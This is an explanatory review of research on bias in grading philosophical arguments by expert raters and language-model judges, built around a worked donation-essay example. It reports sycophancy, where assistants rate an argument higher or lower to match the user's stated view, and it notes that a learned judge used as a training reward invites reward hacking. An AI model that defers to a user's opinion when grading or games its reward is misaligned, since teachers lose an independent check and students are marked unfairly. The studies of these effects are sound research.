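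Three disagreements stayed large. In one, the raters found each other's interpretations of the text implausible. Another was about whether a position already took an objection into account. The position was that the state should make every residential district match the country's ethnic mix, by relocating people if necessary, and the critique objected that people have a right to choose where they live. Overall ratings of the critique ranged from 0.13 to 0.70. A rater could reasonably give it little credit because a supporter of such a plan has presumably thought of this objection, though another could reasonably reply that the position never mentions the right. The third was about an appeal to intuition.

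### Where the raters' views came in

The position in that case was that poverty stops people from using their freedom but doesn't make them less free, because a person is unfree only when others actively interfere with her. The critique compared someone born without legs to someone whose government removed his legs at birth. Neither can walk, and the critic found it odd to say that only the second is unfree to walk.

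All four raters gave this critique 1 for centrality. For strength, Cooper gave it 0.30, two colleagues gave it 0.70 and Oesterheld gave it 0.83. For correctness, Cooper gave it 0.34 and the others gave it 0.90 or more. The distance between Cooper's and Oesterheld's ratings was about 0.40, more than double the usual distance between two experts.

An example like this works only if the reader shares the critic's reaction, and someone who thinks that only interference limits freedom may not. Cooper and colleagues told raters to combine their own intuition with a guess at what most people would find intuitive. They admit that their own intuitions still affected the ratings and that such intuitions are often closely related to a person's view of the conclusion. Cooper's low scores for both strength and correctness also show how one unshared intuition can lower both of a writer's scores.

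Raters' own views also affect their grades when a critique directly attacks a contested claim that the position depends on. If an argument assumes that God exists, or that we should take one box in Newcomb's problem, a rater can hardly judge a critique of that assumption without taking a side.

It can also be hard to decide how much of their own knowledge raters should use when judging a text. For example, one position is that using IVF to select a deaf child is morally similar to deafening a newborn. The critique relies on a *person-affecting view*, on which an act is wrong only if it is worse for someone, and the selected child would otherwise not have existed. The critique seems strong at first because many people find such views attractive, but it is weaker for a rater who knows the standard objections to them. The raters tried to strike a balance but didn't always agree on where.

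The main objection to premise 2 of the donation essay has the same features. A critic might use the earlier example of a neighbour who seems to do nothing wrong when she spends her savings on a holiday. Both graders could give this critique a centrality score of 1, since the argument needs premise 2. The rejecting grader would probably rate the critique as stronger, because she shares the reaction it appeals to. The accepting grader may also know several replies to it.

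Cooper and colleagues found that such cases caused much less disagreement than differences of interpretation did. They add that other raters might have produced a different result.

### How much weight the test can bear

There were only six raters, and most of them built the dataset together. Raters who share a background may agree because they share opinions. If all six accepted premise 2, they would probably agree that the story about the holiday is weak, and their agreement would hide the fact that their opinion of premise 2 had influenced every rating. An agreement effect is visible only when raters disagree about the conclusion, and the paper describes only one clear case of that.

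Discussion can also produce conformity, whatever instructions people receive. Cooper's ratings provide some evidence that conformity wasn't the only reason for the agreement. She rechecked most of her ratings before seeing anyone else's, and her distance from the final average fell from 0.123 to 0.077. Careful rereading therefore had much of the effect on her that discussion had on others. But she had model ratings available while she reread, and colleagues who later moved towards her ratings would also have brought the average closer to them.

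The dataset mostly reflects one person's judgement, since Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques in the 2025 version. She also rechecked the ratings that differed most from those of the best models. This probably removed some mistakes, but it could also have made models look slightly more accurate than they were.

Many of the critiques are poor, with an average overall rating of just over 0.3, and experts can easily agree when a critique is worthless. Raters found strength much harder to judge between about 0.2 and 0.8. When they discussed gaps of less than 0.3 in this range, they sometimes found no concrete reason for them. Most competent student essays belong in this range, and on AQA's 25-mark question about utilitarianism, a gap of 0.3 would be 7.5 marks, more than a whole band.

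A critique also contains less to grade than an essay. It makes one or a few objections to a text the rater has in front of her. An essay writer has to state objections to her own view, answer them and decide how much weight each deserves. Raters often disagreed about what even a short critique meant, so graders of whole essays will probably disagree about meaning more often.

### How closely models match the experts

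The 2025 paper scored models mainly by whether they ranked critiques of the same position in the same order as Cooper. If she gave two critiques 0.9 and 0.2 and a model rated the second one higher, the model lost 0.7 points. The penalty for reversing 0.45 and 0.43 was only 0.02, and the penalty for a tie was half the gap between her ratings. The average loss was 0.080 for GPT-5, 0.083 for o3-pro and 0.090 for Claude Opus 4.1, compared with 0.173 for random ratings. Random ratings get about half of the comparisons wrong, so GPT-5's loss is equivalent to getting about 23 per cent wrong, with each comparison weighted by the gap between Cooper's ratings. Some of the smallest models did no better than chance.

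Those models are now out of date. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports results as of 10 August 2026 on a larger version of LMCA, with 1,461 critiques of 560 positions and 2,140 ratings. LMCA makes up 60 per cent of the index. Another 20 per cent is a consistency test, which checks, for example, whether a model ever gives "A and B" a higher probability than "A". The other 20 per cent is DTBench, a set of questions about decision theory.

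Claude Opus 5 had the highest index score, 73.6 out of 100. The researchers estimate that the best achievable score is about 91, because human ratings are noisy and even a perfect judge would score only about 85 on LMCA. The best LMCA scores were still well below 85. Opus 5 must have scored at least 56 on LMCA, since it would have needed that even with full marks on everything else. Index scores have risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that LMCA will begin to saturate around the summer of 2027.

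The 2025 and 2026 figures are on different scales. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the current LMCA score is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100. Correlation doesn't measure leniency, so a model that rated every critique 0.2 too high would still score 100, although a teacher who did the same would give far too many good marks. The correlation also compares critiques of different positions, so a model can score higher by using clues about who wrote them. In the 2025 version, model-written critiques were disproportionately weak, and the long ones that the researchers wrote themselves were almost always strong.

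*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), by outside researchers, used yet another version, with 763 critiques of 287 positions. It scored models on at most 747 of the critiques, those with a complete set of expert ratings. It used its own shortened rubric and warns that its scores are not comparable with the published ones.

Models do much better on decision theory when the questions have right answers. Epoch AI describes DTBench as 407 such questions, plus 130 about a model's attitudes, such as whether it recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem. The index leaves out the attitude questions. Claude Fable 5 answered 98 per cent of the 407 correctly, so its makers can learn little more from that test. Its judgement of contested arguments could still improve.

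### Does longer reasoning help?

Many models can work through a problem at length before they answer, which has greatly improved their results in mathematics and coding but made little difference on LMCA in 2025. Cooper and colleagues compared ten pairs of models with and without this extended reasoning. It reduced the error in six pairs, increased it in three and left it unchanged in one, and the differences were generally small compared with the margins of error. The researchers' best guess was that developers had trained the reasoning on problems with checkable answers, and that the skill didn't carry over. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues similarly found that, within mathematics, training a model to get final answers right barely improved its labelling of steps.

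More recent evidence comes from a different comparison. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports a small test in which models either reasoned before rating a critique or rated it immediately. Reasoning reduced the ranking error of Claude Opus 4.8 from 0.065 to 0.050, or by 23 per cent. For the smaller Qwen 3.6-27B, the error fell from 0.108 to 0.100. Some reasoning therefore seems to help a strong model. The 2025 comparison was between long and short reasoning, since its prompt told even the models without extended reasoning to think step by step. The newer test doesn't show whether long reasoning now beats short reasoning, and neither does the index, which runs every model at its highest effort.

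### Training a judge on expert ratings

The same researchers trained Qwen 3.6-27B to imitate the expert ratings. The model answers with a single digit from 0 to 9, and its rating is the average of the digits weighted by their probabilities. If it puts half its probability on 6 and half on 8, the rating is 7. Training moves the probabilities towards a bell curve centred on the expert's rating, so it penalises small errors less than large ones.

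Training closed about half of the gap between the model and Opus 4.8 on critiques that were not in the training data. The model improved in all five ways of dividing the data. The researchers tried longer training in one of these divisions, and it helped further, reducing the error from 0.111 before training to 0.053.

Most of the improvement came from recognising bad critiques. Among critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or below in one test set, the untrained model gave 0.9 or more to 29 per cent of the model-written ones and 10 per cent of the human-written ones. After training, it rated none of them that highly. The untrained model may have mistaken fluent writing for good argument. But LMCA includes some critiques chosen because models overrated them, so the comparison with human-written critiques is not entirely fair.

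The trained judge kept its advantage when the critiques were rewritten in English. Its results on Mandarin translations were mixed until the researchers trained it for longer. These results rule out simple memorisation of wording, and the rewriting should also have removed the advantage if the judge had learned only to distrust a certain style.

Rewriting can't show whether the judge has also learned the expert's opinions, because a paraphrase keeps the content she agreed or disagreed with. A model trained on Cooper's ratings alone would learn to give the critique about freedom a strength of 0.30, although her three colleagues gave it 0.70 or more. Using the judge as a training reward could spread one person's intuition through everything the new model writes. The researchers expect reward hacking to be a major problem.

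### Experts and a model judge counterexamples

Judging a counterexample depends heavily on intuition, so we should expect less agreement about counterexamples than about most LMCA critiques. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had models play a game that philosophy students sometimes play. One player defines a concept, another describes a case that the definition gets wrong, and then someone repairs the definition. Five people (the two authors and three philosophy graduate students) and Claude Opus 4.5 each judged 60 counterexamples from games that Opus 4.5 had played against itself.

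The people accepted 32 per cent of the counterexamples on average, while Opus accepted 60 per cent. A person and Opus disagreed in 108 of 300 comparisons, and in 96 of those the person rejected a counterexample that Opus accepted.

The people didn't agree closely with one another either. Pairs of them gave the same verdict about 68 per cent of the time, but two people who each accept about a third of the cases would agree 56 per cent of the time by chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, pairs of people scored between 0.10 and 0.38. Opus scored between 0.23 and 0.46 with individual people, and 0.42 with the majority verdict. So Opus was much more lenient than the people, but it agreed with them about which counterexamples were better at least as well as they agreed with one another.

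The raters also scored each counterexample's importance from 1 to 5, and the correlations between pairs of people ranged from 0.23 to 0.52. LMCA's estimated ceiling of 0.85 implies a correlation of about 0.72 (0.85²) between two experts, if their errors are independent and similar in size. Besides intuition, the difference could reflect LMCA's more detailed rubric, its raters' revision of many scores, or a wider range of quality among its critiques, which would raise correlations.

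The five people and Opus agreed on some cases. They all accepted a stressed professional who plays poker without enjoying it as a counterexample to the definition of a game as an activity done for fun. They disagreed about a later case, in which children play make-believe without fixed rules. Four of the five people said this was not a game, so it couldn't be a counterexample to a definition that excluded it. Opus accepted it, partly on the grounds that developmental psychologists and game theorists count make-believe as a game. Under the LMCA rubric, such an appeal to authority would add nothing to a critique's strength.

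## Do language-model graders favour the conclusions they lean towards?

Claude Opus 4.5 accepted almost twice as many counterexamples as the human raters did. A lenient grader can still be fair if it is equally lenient with both sides, but a student who defends the duty to donate would be at a disadvantage if the grader were lenient only with her opponents.

A *model grader*, a language model used to score answers, could favour one side in several ways. It could show belief bias, accepting an inference because the conclusion fits what the model has learned. It could lean towards one answer to a disputed question and give higher marks to essays that defend it. It could also defer to the person asking, and raise an essay's mark because the teacher says she likes it. These effects need separate tests, since a model that is good at logic may still favour one answer or defer to the teacher.

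### Judging validity

Researchers call belief bias in language models a *content effect*. According to *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), 2022 work by Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues showed that large models had human-like content effects when they judged syllogisms and did other reasoning tasks.

Four years later, the effect was the subject of Task 11 at SemEval, a series of competitions in which research teams test language systems on shared problems. Systems had to classify syllogisms as valid or invalid, regardless of how plausible the conclusions were. In one example, the premises are that not all canines are fish and that no fish are mammals. The conclusion, that every canine is a mammal, is true but doesn't follow from them. Other parts of the task added irrelevant premises, used twelve languages, or did both.

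The organisers' measure starts from a system's accuracy on four groups of arguments: valid and plausible, valid and implausible, invalid and plausible, and invalid and implausible. The students in the second experiment by Evans and colleagues, described earlier, were right on 86, 62, 34 and 87 per cent of these groups respectively. Their content effect would be

plausibility gap = (|86 − 62| + |34 − 87|) / 2 = 38.5

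validity gap = (|86 − 34| + |62 − 87|) / 2 = 38.5

content effect = (38.5 + 38.5) / 2 = 38.5

The same calculation gives 65 for the first experiment and 49.5 for the third. Only the plausibility gap measures belief bias. A system that was right on 95 per cent of valid arguments and 75 per cent of invalid ones, whatever their conclusions, would have a content effect of 10 just because it labels too many arguments valid.

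At least nine of the 35 entries for the basic English task got every answer right, with a content effect of zero. Several of these systems didn't rely on a language model to judge validity. In *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash rewrite each argument in a standard form such as "All B are A", then used a simple program to look up whether that form was valid. Fu, He and colleagues (2026) also got a perfect score by looking up the 24 valid forms. In *dutirshlee at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) came close without a lookup. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on syllogisms with abstract placeholders in place of real-world terms, and it reached 96.34 per cent. The system in *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), which used synthetic training, came first in two of the harder parts.

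For essay grading, it matters more how a model does when it judges alone. Gemini 3 Flash was right on 98.43 per cent of the English arguments, with a content effect of 2.13. That looks like a small remaining bias, but it may be no bias at all. Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, worked out what a system with no bias would show by chance. If its accuracy is a (as a fraction) on every group and each group has N arguments, the expected content effect is about

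200 × √(a(1 − a) / (πN))

The test had 191 arguments, about 48 in each group, so chance alone should give an unbiased system with Gemini's accuracy a content effect of about 2.0. Kartáč and colleagues found that only four entries in the basic task had a content effect significantly above chance.

The official ranking exaggerated such chance differences. Its score was accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect)), which falls steeply once the content effect rises above zero. Two teams that each made one mistake scored 57.68 out of 100, because that mistake made one group look harder than the others. A team that made four mistakes, evidently one in each group, scored 95.81.

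Some of the answers counted as mistakes may also have been correct. Muhamad and colleagues say that Gemini showed a bias towards plausible conclusions when it accepted this argument: no bikes are cars, every bike is a vehicle, so some vehicles are bikes. The task assumes, as Aristotle did, that "every bike" implies that there are bikes, so the conclusion follows from the second premise alone. The answer key called the argument invalid, but a philosophy teacher would accept it, as Gemini did. Kartáč and colleagues discuss an argument of the same form about birds, and explain that it is logically valid but lacks the structure of a proper syllogism.

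Gemini's near-perfect result may depend on the set-up. In an initial experiment by Muhamad and colleagues, accuracy on arguments in their original wording was 92.10 per cent and the content effect was 10.63, more than double what chance would explain. Smaller models have a clear bias. When Kartáč and colleagues asked a four-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to judge 500 syllogisms directly, it was right on 84.17 per cent and had a content effect of 14.67, compared with about 3.7 expected by chance.

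The hardest part of the competition used arguments in several languages that contained irrelevant premises. One system judged the validity of every argument correctly, but the next four in the ranking were right only 85 to 91 per cent of the time. Gemini on its own scored 86.98 per cent, with a content effect of 7.29, not far above the roughly 5.5 expected by chance. An essay resembles this part of the task more than the basic one, since most of its sentences are irrelevant to any particular inference.

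These results suggest that a good current model can correctly score the inference from premises 1–3 to the duty to donate. But the implausible conclusions in the competition conflicted with common knowledge, such as that dogs are not fish. Common knowledge doesn't settle whether we ought to donate, though a model may still lean towards one answer.

### Taking a side on disputed questions

*Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) tested models on about 900 questions that each have two defensible answers. The questions came from ten datasets, one of which the researchers made themselves.

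| Kind of question | Datasets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | Scruples Anecdotes, Moral MoCa | May doctors paralyse one patient to save four from paralysis? |
| Causes | Causal MoCa | Did a father who stopped to help a stranger cause his son's later injury? |
| Ambiguous stories | Alpha NLI | Which of two events better explains the ending? |
| Unsolved problems | KUQ | Are there parallel universes? |
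| Matters of taste | The researchers' own | Is live music more enjoyable than recorded music? |
| Controversies | ProCon, ConflictingQA | Were Adam and Eve real people? |
| Social norms | Social Chemistry, NormAd | Is it rude to bite your nails in public? |

For some datasets, the researchers had records of how people answered, and they chose questions on which people were divided. On the moral and causal MoCa questions they chose, for instance, no more than 70 per cent of respondents gave the same answer.

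Each model first answered each question itself or called it debatable. It then judged two texts of at most 100 words, one arguing for each answer, written by another copy of the same model. In the *pairwise* design, the judge read both texts and picked the better one or declared a tie. In the *pointwise* design, it scored each text from 0 to 10 without seeing the other. The researchers varied the order of the two sides and used a further copy of the model to check that neither text conceded to the other side. They counted a judge as neutral when it declared a tie or gave both texts the same score.

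All five models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, two versions of Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B) were much less neutral as pairwise judges than when they answered the questions themselves. Pointwise judging made them less neutral on controversies, matters of taste and unsolved problems, but more neutral on the ambiguous stories, and its effect on moral dilemmas varied from model to model. Having two copies of a model debate for three rounds before another copy judged them also reduced neutrality on most kinds of question.

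The judges' explanations suggest some of their leanings. In moral dilemmas, they often reasoned like utilitarians and favoured saving more lives. They also promoted vegetarianism on grounds of health and the environment. A judge with these tendencies might well favour the donation essay, because its second premise depends on comparing the bad we can prevent with what we would sacrifice.

But a judge that picks a winner has not necessarily taken a side on the question. A teacher can think it an open question whether we ought to donate and still find one of two essays better argued. Radharapu and colleagues found that judges gave more weight to the quality and presentation of the reasoning than to the stance, and often declared a tie when both sides were well argued. So a fall in neutrality could mean that one text was better. The same model wrote both texts, but it may write more convincingly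 for the side it prefers, in which case a fair judge would also favour the text for that side.

The number of ties can also mislead in the other direction. Suppose two judges each compare 100 pairs of essays. Each pair has one essay arguing for the duty to donate and one arguing against it, and the two essays are equally good.

| Judge | "For" wins | Ties | "Against" wins | Neutrality | Average for "for" |
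|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0% | 0.50 |
| B | 40 | 60 | 0 | 60% | 0.70 |

The last column counts a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Judge A favours neither side, although it should have called every pair a tie. Judge B picks the same side whenever it picks a winner, so it is less fair to students than Judge A, even though it looks far more neutral.

A judge can also produce pointwise ties by failing to distinguish good texts from bad ones. A judge that gave every text 8 out of 10 would count as perfectly neutral. In a preliminary test, GPT-4o appeared extremely neutral because it gave equally low scores to one-word answers such as "Yes" and "No", which contained almost nothing to grade.

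Radharapu and colleagues found that each judge's share of ties hardly changed when different models did the debating, and took this as a sign that a judge's stance is built in. The finding shows more directly that some judges tend to call ties more often than others. The researchers also acknowledge that people can disagree about whether a question is really open, and that neutrality is not always desirable. For example, a model's developers may want it to follow a particular country's law on alcohol.

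A more direct test would hold an essay's quality fixed and vary only its conclusion. Deans-Browne and Singmann came close to doing this for human raters with their "inconsistent" arguments. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* therefore gives good evidence that a model can sound balanced when it answers a question and still pick winners when it judges, but weaker evidence that it picks them because of their conclusions. It also tested models from 2023 and 2024, so the size of the drop is little evidence of how current models behave.

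### Deferring to the person who asks

A model may also take its view of an essay from the user. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues asked AI assistants to comment on arguments, sometimes adding that the user really liked or really disliked the argument. The assistants were more positive about the same text when the user liked it and more negative when the user disliked it. The models in that study are several generations old.

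This kind of deference is especially a problem for teachers who want a second opinion. Suppose the rejecting grader of the donation essay tells a model that she finds premise 2 unconvincing and asks it for a mark. If the model lowers its mark in response to her comment, she will think an independent reader has confirmed her judgement, when she has counted her own view twice. The accepting grader could get the same model to confirm the opposite view of the same essay.

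Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, tested more recent models with related cues. They gave seven judges, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, the same answers with and without an added remark, such as that 92 per cent of reviewers had found the answer helpful or that 87 per cent had found it unhelpful. Other remarks attributed the answer to a strong or weak model, or to someone from a social group with a good or bad reputation, such as "an extremist". In further tests, they changed the answer's length, tone or citations but kept its content. Across the seven types of cue, unfavourable cues lowered scores more than favourable ones raised them.

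The remarks reported other reviewers' opinions, not the user's, and the questions came from benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics and science, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about deference on essays. If the same asymmetry applied to essays, a teacher would hurt a student more by mentioning that she disagreed with the essay than she would help by mentioning that she agreed.

### How closely model marks track human marks

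Model and human markers can also disagree for reasons unrelated to the conclusion. In *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026) had six models from the GPT and Llama families mark more than 5,000 essays that people had already marked. The essays came from American school pupils and from university students learning English. The models received the question and the marking criteria but no special training, which is how the researchers expect most teachers to use them.

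The models' marks agreed relatively weakly with the human marks. Models gave higher marks than people did to short or underdeveloped essays, and lower marks to longer essays with minor grammar or spelling errors. Their marks were consistent with their own comments, in that essays they praised more also scored higher. This consistency makes the marks easier to understand but not more accurate, because a model's comments and marks can reflect the same wrong priorities.

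Earlier studies of essay marking had mixed results. Mathew and colleagues describe one on Italian university essays, in which agreement between models and people was close to chance. In another, on German school essays, GPT models' scores correlated better with teachers' scores than open models' did, but the GPT models overrated the content. Models seem to do better with the short critiques in LMCA, where the raters had a detailed rubric and concentrated on the argument. Neither the school essays nor the English-learners' essays tested philosophical argument, and the newest models in the 2026 study, GPT-5 mini and Llama 4 Scout, are not the strongest available.

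Such habits can look like a leaning. Suppose a model gives every short essay two marks too many, and 70 per cent of the essays against the duty to donate are short, compared with 30 per cent of those in favour. The essays against the duty would then gain

0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.8 marks

on average, even if the model had no preference about donating. For the students in favour, the result would be as unfair as a real leaning, but telling the model to set its opinion aside wouldn't help.

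Listing all such habits in advance is hard, so *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that searches for them. A model rewrites the wrong answer in a pair to exploit a suspected bias, for example by making it longer, while trying to keep it wrong. If the judge then prefers wrong answers more often, the system adds that bias to its list. It then examines the judge's explanations of its mistakes for signs of new biases. It found, for example, a tendency to overvalue new or unusual information.

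On questions with known answers, these rewrites raised the average error rate of seven small judges by 6.9 percentage points. The rise was largest in mathematics, at 11.1 points, although the judges had made the fewest mistakes there at first. Lai and colleagues also used the system to build a harder test on which four of five strong models did no better than guessing. They designed that test to mislead judges, so it doesn't show how often the models make mistakes in ordinary use. The search counts a judgement as mistaken only when the judge prefers the answer known to be wrong, so it needs an answer key and could not directly show that a judge had been too generous to one side of the debate about donating.

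### Looking for the causes inside the model

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents the text so far as a long list of numbers called a *hidden state*. Researchers can compare these states to see what changes when a model makes a biased judgement.

On content effects, Kartáč and colleagues cite a study by Kim and colleagues (2025) that traced the parts of language models involved in judging syllogisms. The models had learned ways of reasoning that don't depend on content, but these were entangled with their knowledge of the world. This would explain why a conclusion's plausibility can affect a model's answer even when the model has learned the rules.

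Xu and colleagues looked inside three medium-sized judges for the effects of their seven cues. Each type of cue moved the hidden state in a characteristic direction. The researchers could then add that direction to the hidden state, or subtract it, while the model was judging

new state = old state + α × bias direction

where α sets the strength. When they added it while the model judged an answer with no cue, the scores became biased as if the cue were there. When they subtracted it while the model judged an answer with an unfavourable cue, the scores went back towards normal. Random changes of the same size had roughly a tenth of the effect or less, so the results don't merely reflect a disturbed model.

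The hidden states also helped to predict bad judgements. Given a random pair of scores, one lowered by a cue and one fair, a simple predictor using the hidden states picked out the lowered score 82 per cent of the time on three benchmarks kept out of training. A predictor that read only the text managed about 63 per cent, where guessing would give 50.

None of the seven cues was agreement with a conclusion, and agreement would be harder to study in the same way. A researcher can add "92% of reviewers found this helpful" to an answer without changing its text, so any difference in the hidden state comes from the remark. To make the donation essay argue against donating, she would also have to change its premises or inferences, so the difference in the hidden state would reflect both the new conclusion and the new argument. The researchers also claim only that their directions are enough to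 produce or remove biased scores, not that the model normally produces them that way.

### Would step scores reduce the leaning?

None of these studies tested whether the same judge's bias towards one side changes when it scores each step instead of giving a single mark. The closest evidence comes from Kartáč and colleagues, who tried different ways of dividing the work on the syllogisms with the same small Qwen3 model.

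| Who gives the verdict, and on what | Accuracy | Content effect |
|---|---|---|
| The model, on the English text | 84.17% | 14.67 |
| The model, on its own logical formulas | 79.22% | 20.21 |
| A theorem prover, on the model's formulas | 95.83% | 2.28 |

Breaking the argument down into formulas did not by itself make the model less biased. The model did worse with the formulas than with the English, perhaps partly because the formulas still contained words such as "computer". The content effect fell sharply only when a theorem prover gave the verdict instead of the model. With the prover, the effect was similar whether the model translated the sentences one at a time (2.28) or all at once (2.14). A larger model might gain more from the formulas, but these figures give no reason to assume that dividing up an argument removes a grader's bias.

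The pairwise results in *Arbiters of Ambivalence* suggest that comparing essays directly is riskier than scoring them separately. But a pointwise judge still gives one score to a whole text, and identical scores are easier to get than a declared tie, so the difference between the two methods doesn't show what scoring individual steps would do.

Scoring each step separately could plausibly help with the donation essay's inferences, since Gemini 3 Flash answered questions of that kind almost perfectly. It would help less with premise 2, where a model that leans against the duty to donate could still deduct as many marks as it would under a single score. If the model gives all its scores in one response, its judgement of premise 2 could also affect its scores for the inferences, a halo effect that may also have occurred among Mahoney's reviewers.

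## How can a grading scheme limit and measure the effect of the grader's view?

The two graders of the donation essay can disagree about premise 2 and still give useful marks. A marking scheme can keep that disagreement in one row of the mark sheet, where the student can see it, and a department can then test whether it affects the marks in the other rows.

### Marking the donation essay

The graders first agree to reconstruct the argument as the five numbered lines. They add no premise between lines 4 and 5 because the student never commits to one. Suppose her full essay also supports premise 2 with the pond case and answers the objection that the premise is too demanding. The two graders award marks out of 100 as follows.

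| Part of the essay | Available | Accepting grader | Rejecting grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise 1 (suffering and death are bad) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Premise 2 (the duty to prevent bad things) | 30 | 24 | 10 |
| Premise 3 (donating prevents them) | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Step from the premises to the duty to donate | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Step from that duty to equal blame | 15 | 3 | 3 |
| Handling of objections | 20 | 18 | 18 |
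| Total | 100 | 78 | 64 |

For each step, the graders assume that the lines it rests on are true and judge how far those lines should persuade a reader with no view on the step's conclusion. For each premise, they judge how far the student's reasons should persuade an informed, undecided reader. Premise 1 needs no defence because both sides accept it.

The marks for objections depend on whether the student states a serious objection fairly and whether her reply addresses it. The grader scores how convincing the reply is under premise 2, because a grader who dislikes that premise could otherwise deduct marks for it twice. Peczuh, Ashok Kumar and colleagues made a similar change to a rubric for school essays in *Toward LLM-supported Automated Assessment of Critical Thinking Subskills*, so that one mistake would not lower the score on several criteria.

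Before reading the essay, each grader also writes down how confident they are that we ought to donate. The accepting grader might write 0.85 and the rejecting grader 0.2. If they did this afterwards, a good essay might already have changed their minds. Their agreement would then seem to have raised the mark, when the essay's quality had raised both. Stating a view first could prompt graders to use it when marking, but in Deans-Browne and Singmann's second experiment, the order in which people rated the claims and the arguments made no difference.

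The two totals differ by 14 marks, all from premise 2. Both graders give full marks for the step to the duty to donate and 3 out of 15 for the step to equal blame. The student could not have learned this from two holistic marks of 78 and 64. The graders could also report an agreed mark of 54 out of 70 for the rest of the answer and a range of 10 to 24 for premise 2.

Halving the weight of premise 2 would cut the gap from 14 marks to 7. But most of the philosophical dispute is about premise 2, so the scheme would give little credit for the hardest thinking in the essay.

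These scores show how the graders could mark the essay if they followed the rules. The experiments on belief bias suggest that the rejecting grader might in fact give only 14 out of 20 for the step to the duty to donate. One essay wouldn't show whether her view lowered the score or she is strict in general.

### Measuring the agreement effect

To separate strictness from agreement, both graders can mark a second essay that argues against the duty to donate.

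| | Essay for | Essay against | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader in favour | 78 | 66 | 72 |
| Grader opposed | 64 | 76 | 70 |
| Average | 71 | 71 | |

The agreement effect is the average mark from graders who share an essay's conclusion minus the average mark from graders who reject it.

(78 + 76)/2 − (66 + 64)/2 = 77 − 65 = 12

Both essays average 71, although each grader scores the essay they agree with 12 marks above the other essay. The grader who favours the duty is also 2 marks more generous on average, so the graders differ by 14 marks on the essay for the duty and by only 10 on the essay against it.

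Four marks are too few for a reliable estimate of the agreement effect. If each mark has a random error with a standard deviation of 5, the estimate also has a standard deviation of 5, so the true effect could easily be anywhere between 2 and 22. With 25 graders on each side, each marking both essays, the estimate's standard deviation falls to 1. Detecting an effect of 2 marks would take about 50 graders on each side, half as many as if each group marked only one essay.

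*I Am Right, You Are Wrong* used this design with about 660 people, including both believers in the effects of violent video games and sceptics. Everyone rated one study that found an effect and one that found none. On average, believers gave the study that found an effect 4.71 and the other 3.21, while sceptics gave them 3.36 and 4.15. Believers therefore favoured the study they agreed with by 1.50 points and sceptics by 0.79, so the average agreement effect was about 1.1 points, or nearly one standard deviation.

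That figure is probably larger than a marking scheme would produce. The ratings combined how convincing and how replicable each study seemed, and raters can reasonably use prior knowledge to predict whether a result will replicate. They also weren't trying to give a student a fair mark.

### Making the essays equally good

The tie at 71 means little unless the two essays are equally good. Suppose the essay for the duty to donate deserves 6 marks more. The grader in favour puts it 12 ahead, so her view accounts for only 6 of those marks. The grader opposed puts it 12 behind instead of 6 ahead, so his view accounts for 18 marks. The average agreement effect is still 12, because the difference in quality cancels out, but the opposed grader is three times as biased as the other.

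A department can measure the average effect of graders' views with essays of unequal quality, provided both groups of graders would respond to the difference in quality in the same way. To find out which graders are biased, it needs essays of equal quality, which are hard to produce. One person could write both, but she may argue better for her own side. Other people could rate the essays beforehand, but their own views might give the ratings the same bias that the experiment is meant to measure.

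It helps to give both essays the same structure. The second essay might argue that no real duty requires people to give away most of what they own, that a duty to donate would require this, and that there is therefore no duty to donate. Like the original, it makes a valid inference from a disputed premise. But the two disputed premises may not be equally plausible, and nobody can judge whether they are without taking a side.

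An alternative is to give both essays the same known flaw and count how many graders catch it. The original already moves from a claim about duty to a claim about blame. The second essay could move from "we have no duty to donate" to "so whoever donates deserves no more praise than someone who spends the money on a holiday". That doesn't follow either, since people can deserve praise for doing more than their duty. Graders on both sides should mark the step down, whatever they think of the rest of the essay.

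The trial with orthopaedic reviewers that EASE summarises used planted errors in this way. Reviewers found an average of 0.85 errors in the version that reported no difference between treatments and 0.41 in the version with a positive result. Both versions contained the same errors, so a difference in quality could not explain the gap.

The flaws have to be equally easy to spot, which the researchers can check with readers who see only the two lines in question. Some graders should also get versions without the flaw. Suppose graders who reject the conclusion mark down 80 per cent of flawed steps and 40 per cent of good ones, while graders who accept it mark down 60 and 20 per cent. Counting only the flawed steps would make the first group look more careful, but they mark down both flawed and good steps 20 percentage points more often.

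Even a well-measured agreement effect doesn't reveal its cause. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, criticise experiments in which participants rate the same method after being told it reached a welcome or an unwelcome conclusion. Switching the conclusion changes other things that affect people's reasoning, so the difference in ratings may not come from wanting a particular answer. For example, a grader who finds a conclusion implausible may honestly suspect a hidden flaw. The student loses the same marks either way, but a remedy for wishful thinking may not help a grader whose suspicion is sincere.

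### Telling graders to ignore the conclusion

Telling graders to ignore the conclusion is easy, but the evidence that it works is weak. *Debiasing by instruction* (1994) reports three experiments with syllogisms. In the first two, people given instructions stressing logical necessity still showed belief bias, even when the researchers exactly copied the procedure of an earlier experiment in which such instructions had worked. Different instructions reduced the bias in the third experiment. The study concludes that detailed instructions can reduce belief bias but not eliminate it.

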